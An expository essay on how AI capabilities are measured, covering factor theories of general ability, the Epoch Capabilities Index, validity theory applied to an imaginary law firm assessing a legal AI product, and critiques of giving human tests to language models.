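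Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist and critic of Spearman, suggested that the mind contains many small, independent processes and that each task uses a sample of them. Tests then correlate because their samples overlap. If there are 1,000 equally important processes and two tests each use a random 500, the tests will share 250 on average, and their correlation will be 250/500, or 0.5. The example with two loadings of 0.71 gave the same correlation, but nothing in this imaginary mind corresponds to a general ability. If tests use random samples, the whole table of correlations will look as if a single factor had produced it.

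According to a third explanation, called *mutualism*, abilities start out separate and help each other grow. A child who reads well learns more words. Her larger vocabulary makes arguments easier to follow, and that makes harder books worth reading. By the time psychologists test her, her abilities have risen together without a common cause.

The prediction formula works under all of these explanations, as long as the person comes from the population in which researchers measured the correlations and the new test resembles the ones they used. So a school can predict French marks from English marks without knowing what *g* is.

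The explanations lead to different predictions about a new kind of task. If there is a common cause, success on the old tests is a reason to expect success on any task that depends on that cause. Under sampling, it is a reason only to the extent that the new task uses the same processes, and performance on a task that uses none of them can't be predicted from the old tests. Under mutualism, the prediction depends on whether the new skill developed alongside the others, which it might not have in someone with an unusual education.

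Heavy practice on one task makes the score a less reliable guide to other abilities, whichever explanation is right. If a girl drills one type of puzzle until she scores two standard deviations above average, a common cause would be no stronger than before. Under sampling, she would improve only at tasks that use the processes she had trained. Under mutualism, the benefit could spread further, but it would take time. Her score just after the drilling would therefore exaggerate her other abilities, and the same concern applies to a model trained on thousands of similar games. A correlation among schoolboys also cannot establish how abilities go together in machines, which would require scores from many machines on many tests.

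### One scale for AI models

Epoch AI calculates its ranking of models, the Epoch Capabilities Index, from such scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*<sub>*b*</sub>(*C*<sub>*m*</sub> − *D*<sub>*b*</sub>)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

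The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability, and it is low when a benchmark mixes very easy tasks with very hard ones.

The paper gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77 and GPT-5 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, their predicted scores would be 23%, 33% and 88%. Capability plays the same role as *g* in the one-factor model, but the curve relating it to scores flattens at both ends. This is because, as Spearman explained in 1927, right answers on a test that is too hard are mostly flukes, and wrong answers on one that is too easy are mostly slips.

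Few models take the same tests, so the index has to link their results. Suppose an old model took an easy benchmark and a medium one, while a new model took the medium one and a hard one. Their scores on the medium benchmark show how far apart the models are, which helps to place the easy and hard benchmarks on the same scale. Ho and colleagues do this for all the scores at once, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. They had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible pairings. They left out any model with fewer than four results. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, and the published index uses larger numbers.

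Epoch AI also converts the index back into an expected score on each benchmark. In its data, a model's score depends heavily on the benchmark. Epoch AI lists a version of GPT-5 mini at 142 on the index, with 78% on a mock mathematics competition but 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. GPT-5 nano, three points lower on the index, scored 8% on FrontierMath.

On benchmarks with more than 40 results, the predictions account for an average of 81% of the variation in scores. This probably overstates the method's accuracy, because the researchers fitted it to the same scores. They also compared the index with a measure it doesn't include, the *time horizon*, which is how long people need for the tasks that an AI can complete. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 62% for the typical single benchmark. This fits the one-factor model,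 which predicts that a varied battery will do better than one test.

Some of this success comes from comparing very unequal models. Newer models are better than old ones at nearly everything, so almost any two measures will correlate when the data run from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The ten best models in the paper were within about 0.2 units of each other, less than a quarter of the distance from GPT-4o to GPT-5. The index would be much less useful for choosing among those ten, and each model's particular strengths would matter more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, did better than predicted on a test of repairing software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that uses images.

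Ho and colleagues say that a single number cannot fully capture what a model can do, and that they assumed it could for simplicity. Their index is therefore evidence of a general ability only to the extent that its predictions hold up. Analysts of nearly the same data have found a second dimension that separates coding from vision and mathematics.

The equation also shows why one near-perfect score is a poor measure of a model's capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 3, the difference between Astra's 98.6% and 99.9%, which may be only luck, would imply a capability gap of 0.88 units, as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A near-perfect score shows that the model's capability is well above the benchmark's difficulty, but measuring how far above requires a harder benchmark.

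## The view that every step from score to claim needs its own evidence

A law firm in Ontario is considering buying an AI product to draft advice for people who have lost their jobs, and reads that the underlying model answered 90% of the questions in a legal benchmark correctly. If tests reveal a general ability, the score is some reason to expect good drafts. Validity theorists would reply that the benchmark differs from the firm's work in several ways, and that the firm needs evidence about each difference before relying on the score.

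The firm is imaginary. Reynolds (2026) uses a similar firm in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* to show how evidence from separate studies can fail to combine.

On this view no test is valid in itself, so asking whether the benchmark is valid would not help the firm. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) reports that the professional standards of three American associations apply the term to what people conclude from scores and how they propose to use them. The same 90% score may be good evidence that the model can answer more questions of this kind but poor evidence that it can advise a client. The measurement theorist Michael Kane counts an interpretation as valid if it is clearly stated and supported by appropriate evidence, so a vague one, such as "the model understands law", fails regardless of the data.

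### From predicting behaviour to measuring a quality

Psychologists once commonly defined a test's validity as its correlation with an outside criterion. That definition is enough when the tester cares only about the criterion. An employer who gives applicants a test with blocks, for example, cares only whether the scores predict good work. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, dealt with the harder case in which no single criterion captures the quality being tested.

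Their example is a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The correlation needs no interpretation if the test is used only to predict sweating. But if a psychologist says the test measures proneness to anxiety, a rival could say it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat at the news. Researchers need other findings to choose between these explanations. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with how badly people think after painful electric shocks, but not with career aims or social class, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

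The score on legal questions could likewise reflect either legal reasoning or skill at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources. Reynolds points out that such explanations can predict the same results on every benchmark question but different results on a real request. Adding more questions of the same kind may never show which explanation is right.

Constructs are worth this effort because people want predictions about situations nobody has tested. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a counsellor who must predict how someone will behave in unusual circumstances. They also saw that a test can become more trusted than the standard first used to check it. Thermometer readings once had to match roughly how hot things felt, but nobody now corrects a thermometer by touch. So people building a legal benchmark can reasonably start from lawyers' opinions of a model's answers, even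 though lawyers can be wrong.

In 1989 the psychologist Samuel Messick widened the idea of validity. He treated it as a judgement about whether the evidence justifies what people infer from a score, and he included the ethical consequences of using the score (Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for some purpose. The distinction is useful to the law firm, which might accept that a product is competent in employment law and still reject it because it puts confidential files at risk. But the firm needs both kinds of evidence before it buys, whether or not both count as evidence of validity.

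Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. The evaluator first writes down the inferences that lead from the test to the decision, then looks for evidence for and against each one. According to the practical guide *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, there are four such inferences, and all assessment ultimately serves a decision that someone has to defend. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adapts the procedure to AI. It borrows Kane's comparison of the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which can't be crossed if one span collapses, however strong the others are.

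### Four steps from the score to the client

*Scoring* turns an answer into a mark. The firm has to know that the marks are right, which requires a sensible rule and markers who agree. Bad rules are easy to overlook. In ImageNet, an image-recognition test, a response counted as correct if any of the model's five guesses was the right label. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that for a picture of a miniature schnauzer, the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" would earn full marks. A legal benchmark would have the same weakness if it gave credit for citing the right case even when the answer also cited four wrong ones.

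*Generalisation* is the step from these questions to others that the same test could have contained. It holds if the questions had no influence on the model, are independent samples from one population, and are numerous enough. The last condition is the easiest to check. If the 90% comes from 200 randomly chosen questions, its standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about two percentage points, so the model's average over all such questions probably lies between 86% and 94%. With 2,000 questions, the range would be about 89% to 91%.

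More questions do not help if they were in the model's training data, or if they are slight variations on a few templates. Jo and Wilson (2026) also note in *Position* that a benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each question, although rephrasing a question can systematically change a model's answers. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet using the original method, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their ranking. If legal benchmarks behave similarly, the firm can rely on scores more for judging which product is better than for estimating how often either will be wrong.

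*Extrapolation* is the step from the test to different tasks outside it, and the firm has almost no evidence for this step. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), an article from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, distinguishes the tasks that an assessment might reasonably have included from the wider domain of interest. In the firm's case the two differ greatly. Each benchmark question came with the legal materials the model needed. Clients bring only a problem, so the product has to find the current law, tell a controlling case from one that is merely similar, and link each statement to a source.

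The firm could support this step by testing the product on real requests and comparing its memos with lists of authorities that lawyers prepared independently. Or it could check whether, across many products, higher benchmark scores go with fewer defects in such memos. Extrapolation fails when the important errors arise in parts of the job that the test left out.

Buyers of legal research tools have already faced this problem. Vendors advertised products as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the products searched trustworthy legal databases. They inferred the reliability of the answers from the reliability of the database. Reynolds reports that Magesh and colleagues (2025) found the vendors gave no empirical evidence for these claims. When the researchers tested the tools, those from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on more than 17% of queries,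 and Thomson Reuters's gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These figures describe the products of that time, so a later version needs its own test.

The last step is the *decision*. With a perfect forecast of defects, the firm would still have to compare its options. It could do without the product, use it only to suggest searches, or have a lawyer check every line of its drafts. Even if the drafts are good, the purchase could be a mistake if checking them takes a lawyer longer than writing them would. Similarly, a school may know that a readiness test predicts children's marks but not whether low scorers would gain from starting a year later.

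### What the designers of AI benchmarks report

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) apply this approach to AI in *Measurement to Meaning* by asking how far a claim is from the measurement behind it. They imagine a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. A claim that the system can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra concerns a *criterion*, something testers can measure directly. It takes much more support to claim that the system reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, because such reasoning is a *construct*, which testers can't measure directly.

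Salaudeen and colleagues find the claim about linear algebra reasonable because olympiad problems often involve undergraduate techniques. That is doubtful, since contestants can solve the problems with school mathematics. But anyone could easily discover the mistake by giving the system the textbook questions, while no equally simple test would settle the claim about expert reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues also stress that a benchmark too narrow to support a broad claim may still support a modest one. The distinction has legal consequences, because the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society.

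Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark designers supply the evidence that validity theorists want. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024, for relevant keywords and found 2,189 matches. They cut these to 522 with the help of a small AI model. From those, 29 experts selected the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

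| What the paper did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The low figure for statistics concerns generalisation, because readers can't tell a real difference between models from luck without an estimate of uncertainty. The figures for realistic settings and real-world tasks concern extrapolation. Even the 78.2% is less reassuring than it looks, because nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas such as harmlessness.

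The percentages are approximate. Two experts reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies release without peer review. A missing check does not prove that a benchmark misleads. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, to be generally valid as a measure of school mathematics, although its designers did not analyse the models' errors, and scores have probably risen partly because models had seen the questions in training. They also want more clarity when people treat its scores as a measure of logical reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared the rankings that differently labelled benchmarks produce and found that a benchmark's label is a weak guide to such limits.

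### Sound studies that do not form a chain

A firm with good evidence for every step can still make mistakes when it joins the steps. Reynolds recommends describing the end of one step and the start of the next under five headings: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Where the descriptions differ, someone has to find evidence that connects the two.

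Suppose that a model answers 90% of the benchmark questions correctly, and that in a separate study lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in a product's drafts. Both results can be correct without showing that the final memos are reliable. The product might still miss a controlling case on 20% of requests. The benchmark did not involve searching for cases, and a missing case leaves no false citation for a lawyer to notice. Unless the lawyers ran their own searches, a fifth of the memos would have a serious gap.

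The conclusion can be wrong even when the descriptions match. Suppose the firm tries two products on the same 100 requests. The product with the lower benchmark score produces 40 defective drafts, and the one with the higher score produces 10. Lawyers catch 45 of the 50 defects, or 90%. If the firm applied that rate to both products, it would expect four defective memos from the low scorer and one from the high scorer. But if all of the low scorer's defects are invented citations, which the lawyers catch, and half of the high scorer's are missing cases, which they overlook, the low scorer ends up with no defective memos and the high scorer with five.

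The general rule is

P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ<sub>*d*</sub> P(*Z* | *D* = *d*, *B*) × P(*D* = *d* | *B*)

where *B* is the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the memo after review. The firm needs to know how well review works for drafts from products with a given score. It has only the average for all drafts, P(*Z* | *D*), which is a safe substitute if the score makes no difference to how well review works.

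Often the firm would do better to abandon the chain and test the whole procedure on its own work. In Reynolds's example, it takes 200 old requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice an employee was due. The product drafts a memo for each, then another after the testers have slipped irrelevant cases into its search results. For each kind of request and condition, the firm wants 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the reviewed memos have a serious defect. It will also tolerate no citation that leads nowhere. Reynolds made up these results:

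| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | Defeated |

Two defects in 200 is a rate of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.1%, so a single memo makes the difference between a pass and no verdict. The firm could use the product for termination clauses, with review, as long as its search results are of the ordinary kind. This conclusion is about as narrow as a finding of capacity under English law. The result is also no evidence for or against the benchmark, because the firm tested one product with one benchmark score and cannot tell whether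 a higher score would have meant fewer defects.

Reynolds concedes that Kane's framework already has room for these checks, and invented numbers cannot show how often real chains fail. His advice still seems well suited to AI, where nobody observes the whole chain. The developer runs the benchmark, another company may build the product, and only the firm sees what reaches clients.

### What makes a score a measure of an ability

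Validity theorists disagree about what an ability such as reasoning is. Freiesleben defends Cronbach and Meehl's view that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of predicted relations to particular tasks and to other constructs. In one such network, people who reason well should be good at continuing number sequences and solving logical puzzles. They should also tend to have a good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but they need not have more emotional intelligence than others. Without such a network, calling a benchmark a test of "reasoning" implies no predictions that could turn out false.

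To apply this to AI, researchers would write down the network, build a test for each task in it, run many models on the tests and check whether the correlations match the predictions. Freiesleben points out that this is easier with models than with people, because people tire of taking tests. He would start from the network that psychologists have established for humans, so that "reasoning" keeps its usual meaning, and revise it if necessary.

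A failed prediction is hard to interpret. If models do very well on reasoning and badly on working memory, the tests may be poor or the network may be wrong for machines, and the correlations alone don't show which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. That is reasonable while so many benchmarks have the gaps that Bean and colleagues found, but researchers who always blamed the tests would never discover that the network was wrong for machines.

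The psychometrician Denny Borsboom argues that correlations are not enough. On his account, which Freiesleben discusses, a test measures an ability only if the ability exists and differences in it *cause* differences in the scores. A thermometer measures temperature because heat makes the mercury expand. Among children, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size doesn't measure vocabulary. A larger network would probably reveal this, since the correlation should largely vanish among children of the same age. Borsboom's account also explains why shoe size fails as a measure, because differences in vocabulary don't cause differences in shoe size.

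Freiesleben objects that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal property. Researchers who look inside models have mainly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can currently meet Borsboom's standard for AI, but it does little to show that the standard is wrong. Borsboom could reply that nobody yet knows whether these benchmarks measure reasoning, but that they may still be useful for prediction.

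Reynolds thinks that the chain can be checked without settling whether the model "really" reasons. He seems right that if the firm has tested reviewed memos on a fair sample of its own requests, it can decide whether to use the product for such requests. But the firm might also want to know how the product would handle a kind of request that nobody has sampled. For that it needs some theory of what the ability is, as the counsellor does when forecasting behaviour in unusual circumstances. The dispute about reasoning therefore matters little for narrow claims but a great deal for claims about general intelligence.

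### Deciding within weeks

An obvious objection to this standard is that it takes too long to meet. Reynolds's imaginary study needs 400 old files, two experienced lawyers to list the right authorities for each, and separate markers for the drafts and the final memos. The developer may replace the model before the firm finishes. Psychologists have had Cronbach and Meehl's advice since 1955, yet Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow it and that the construct validity of many popular measures is unknown. A manager who has to choose a product by the end of the month may wonder why she should be stricter than most psychologists are.

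She can be less strict if she makes a narrower claim. Reynolds suggests that a firm without the resources for a full study could check a modest number of closed files, then run the product alongside ordinary work for a while without letting it affect what clients receive. A narrow claim can be fairly quick to test. If 99 randomly chosen memos contain no serious defects, the firm can be 95% confident that the defect rate is below 3%, because at a rate of 3% a sample of that size would have no defects less than 5% of the time (0.97<sup>99</sup> ≈ 0.049). Checking the memos at half an hour each would take about 50 hours. If even one had a serious defect, the firm could no longer be 95% confident that the rate is below 3%.

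When a new version of the model comes out, the firm can keep its marking rules and lists of authorities and repeat only the tests that the change affects. It can also start with the weakest step, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend. A firm that has only a benchmark score may learn more from an afternoon with ten real requests than from another thousand benchmark questions. But an evaluator who is free to narrow the claim can keep narrowing it until the product passes. Reynolds's remedy is to write the claim down before seeing the results, which limits the problem but does not remove it.

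This answer to the complaint works for the law firm because its lawyers can safely go on writing advice themselves until the evidence arrives. A developer with weak evidence that its model could help someone build a weapon can use validity theory to see which step is uncertain, but the theory does not settle what the developer should assume in the meantime.

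## The view that tests made for humans mislead about machines

A law graduate who passes the bar exam can do many things the exam does not test. She remembers what a client told her that morning, notices when a contract has a page missing, and can tell a case she has read from one she has made up. Examiners can leave these abilities out because people who know enough law to pass nearly always have them, but a machine might pass in a different way and lack them.

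Validity theorists want evidence for every step from a score to a claim. Some critics of AI benchmarks add that the evidence for human tests does not count when a machine takes them, because researchers collected it from humans. In the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter accept that a good result in the bar exam predicts a competent lawyer, but write that for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself". *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) mentions three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. Citing only real cases is the kind of ability that bar examiners assume human candidates have, though nothing suggests that these lawyers had relied on an AI system's exam score.

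### Equal scores with different meanings

A test has *measurement invariance* if equal scores mean equal ability, or an equal amount of some other trait, in whichever groups the tester compares. Sühr and colleagues use this definition:

F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*, *g*) = F(*X* | *ξ* = *y*)

Here *X* is the set of answers, *ξ* the trait, *g* a group and F the probability distribution of the answers. At every level *y* of the trait, members of the group must have the same chance of giving each answer as everyone else. If two people are equally sociable, knowing that one is a woman should not help predict her answers.

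Personality tests are a simple example of how this can fail. Suppose people rate two statements, "I am talkative" and "I tend to be quiet", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The scorer reverses the second rating, so that 5 becomes 1, and averages the two. A moderately sociable woman rates both statements 3 and scores 3. A language model that strongly agrees with everything rates both 5 and also scores 3. Her score predicts fairly well how she will behave at a party, but the model's score reflects only its habit of agreeing.

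Sühr and colleagues point out that some models do repeat the same answer in this way. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which three models took a standard personality test. Their bias towards agreeing was as large as 1.5 points, and their answers did not group into five traits as people's answers do. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in realistic tasks, and some of the correlations were negative. Where the correlation is negative, a company that chooses a model for its good score will tend to get worse behaviour.

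Sühr and colleagues compare giving human tests to machines to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm, which may produce a number although the robot has no pulse. The comparison fits personality better than ability, since a model that solves an equation really has solved it. If an ability test lacks measurement invariance, meaning that its scores don't measure the same thing in models and people, this mainly rules out direct comparisons such as "this model is a better lawyer than 90% of candidates". The same exam could still help predict which of two models will draft better contracts, if researchers have checked on models that its scores predict this.

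Writing new tests for AI would not necessarily solve the problem, because the same score can also mean different things for different models or on different versions of a test. MMLU, a popular benchmark of general knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training in law would raise a model's average. Sühr and colleagues think it absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared translations of school mathematics problems with the English originals. After adjusting for the overall difference between languages, it found that an average of 48% of the problems were significantly easier or harder in translation.

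### Finite tests and bought skill

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, reject the idea of a benchmark for general ability. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum said to contain everything in the world. He walks through odd collections such as the Carrot Room, opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and ends up outside. Raji and colleagues argue that benchmarks of "language understanding" are as arbitrary as the museum's collections. GLUE's designers asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped some for practical reasons such as licensing. Yet when a model beat the human score on GLUE's successor in 2021, Microsoft called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

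A finite set of questions can represent a much larger set if it is a random sample. But nobody has a list of all the tasks that require understanding language, so nobody can draw such a sample, and adding more tasks doesn't solve that problem. The argument doesn't apply to narrower benchmarks, and Raji and colleagues recommend using benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks. It also doesn't show that a varied set of tests is useless for prediction. Epoch AI's index predicts some results that it doesn't include, but that finding doesn't extend to "everything else".

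*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) explains why a skill that would be impressive in a person may not be impressive in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have a general ability to learn that she could have applied to other things. A chess program's skill can come from its programmers' knowledge or from enormous amounts of practice. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill in this way without making the system any better at learning. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard, one after a hundred games and the other after ten million, the first is much more intelligent by this definition.

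IQ tests are also open to this objection. In the 1960s a researcher called Evans wrote a program that solved the geometric puzzles found in such tests, but he had worked out the method himself and the program only applied it. Psychologists assume that people have not practised for an IQ test, an assumption they can't make about software. Chollet therefore wants tests made of tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

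The distinction is convincing, though it matters less to some users than to others. Chollet accepts performance on a task as a good measure when people only want that task done. A company that needs invoices sorted doesn't care how much training the skill took, unless the invoices change. His argument also implies that some successes should be taken seriously. He helped create the ARC tests to measure how well systems learn unfamiliar tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's result on secret games is much harder to dismiss than a chess rating, even if training on similar games may explain part of it.

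### Correct definitions, wrong applications

If a pupil can explain what a haiku is, her teacher will usually assume that she can recognise one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will both define and write haiku wrongly, so a single question can expose the mistake.

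Let *f*\* be the correct understanding of a concept and F<sub>h</sub> the set of all ways people understand or misunderstand it. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions for which *f*\* is the only member of F<sub>h</sub> that gives all the correct answers. A good exam consists of keystones. But a machine's misunderstandings may lie outside F<sub>h</sub>, so it could answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong about the concept elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend.

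The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to recognise examples, to produce one that met certain conditions, and to edit a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept. The models failed 40% of the production tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They gave wrong answers about 28% of the time on the recognition tasks, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 55% because it uses a scale where 100% means guessing. In one case GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and then correctly judged that the word did not rhyme.

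The study's main weakness is that it had no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues assume that people who can define a concept can use it, and support this with examples of errors they think no such person would make. The assumption seems right for rhymes but is more doubtful for game theory, where plenty of students can recite a definition without being able to construct an example. The figures therefore probably exaggerate how unusual the models' failures were.

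It is also unclear whether the result holds for newer models, as the latest ones in the study date from early 2025. They include some of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and these had mixed results. DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, compared with 29% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, when models judged examples they had produced, R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini almost never contradicted themselves, while GPT-4o often did. In a third test, the models wrote new questions on topics from MMLU, answered them and then graded the answers, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. These rates therefore can't be used to predict how often GPT-6 Astra would misapply a concept.

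### Clinical tests given to models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, adapted three established psychological tests for ten models. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a pattern. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, she works out an unstated rule for matching cards and has to notice when it changes. In the spatial working memory test, she searches boxes for hidden tokens and loses marks for opening boxes she should know are empty. When the tests were in text, the best models matched or beat a small group of human volunteers (nine to eleven, depending on the test). The models did worse when the tests used pictures.

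A low score on the test with boxes may be a sign of poor memory in a patient, but it must have some other cause in the models tested. The volunteers averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to rely on memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of earlier moves, so most of their errors came from forgetting. The models always had the record, yet several still scored close to zero on the hard picture version.

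Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when it received the picture with a text description that added no new information, so its difficulty looks more like trouble reading pictures. Even the strongest models' typical mistake, reopening an empty box, could come from misreading which box is which. If so, someone who saw only the picture results would have wrongly concluded that GPT-5 could not keep track of a search.

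The study also contains evidence against the sceptical view. The models' average scores on the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, so tests made for humans can be useful for ranking machines. With only ten models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.5 and 0.97. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro also tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that the volunteers found harder. The other eight models showed either no such pattern or the opposite one.

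### When a failure misleads

Babies drop their toys, but when psychologists put on a puppet show, they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to know about gravity but have poor control of their hands. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, uses this example to argue that a failure may be due to the test.

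Firestone thinks machines deserve equally fair tests. Image-recognition systems became notorious for labelling meaningless patterns as things such as a crossword puzzle, but they could answer only from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from similar lists, people picked the machine's label more often than chance. A fair test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees lack the vocal tract for speech, so researchers tried to teach sign language to one chimpanzee, who still failed to learn its grammar.

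In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) use the term *auxiliary oversight* for the mistake of treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing. One study found that people handled deeply nested sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

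This defence could excuse any failure, so it needs a limit. Millière and Rathkopf accept an obstacle as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is unrelated to the ability being tested. The second condition is sometimes hard to judge. Models that did well on analogies between strings of letters did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a programming tool. It is debatable whether keeping track of an unfamiliar order is separate from reasoning by analogy or part of it.

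Millière and Rathkopf also criticise *mechanistic chauvinism*, the assumption that a method unlike the human one can't be real competence. A model that has memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it will fail on any sum outside the table, but a model with a general procedure for addition can, even if no person would do it that way. This criticism is a strong reply to Riemer and Peter, who argue largely from differences such as models' lack of bodies or needs, but it doesn't answer Mancoridis and colleagues, whose evidence consists of wrong answers. A tester who suspects that an unfamiliar method will fail on other tasks isn't biased, as long as she tries those tasks.

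Critics can also be unfair by overrating people. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of human competence, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's mistakes as slips. The best way to avoid this is to give people the same test under matching conditions, which would have made the study of definitions much more informative.

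### Failures that later disappeared

Many failures that critics took as proof of a missing ability have since been overcome. Firestone's example of a deep difference between people and machines was judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image-recognition networks did little better than chance at this, and on one problem that people learn from six examples, the best network still failed after a million. Firestone had ruled out the obvious alternative explanations, though he mentioned in a footnote that others had found an inefficient solution. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, then argued that such visual reasoning might not require feedback connections, which these networks lack. The networks may have failed more because they were inefficient than because they were incapable in principle.

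The significance of a later success depends on how it came about. If the same model succeeds once testers change the format, as with the nested sentences, the original failure was misleading. If only a newer model succeeds, the claim may have been true of the old model but wrongly extended to all machines of that kind. If the developer trained the model on the questions or close copies of them, the success is weak evidence of broader ability.

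Three leading models scored between 2.7% and 8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, when it came out in early 2025. A year later, the best score was 38.3%. The first scores were low partly because the exam's designers had thrown out every question that the leading models could answer. Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to developers optimising for the exam. They may be partly right, but nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of the rise reflects a real gain in knowledge. Comparing old and new models on fresh questions of the same kind would help to show this.

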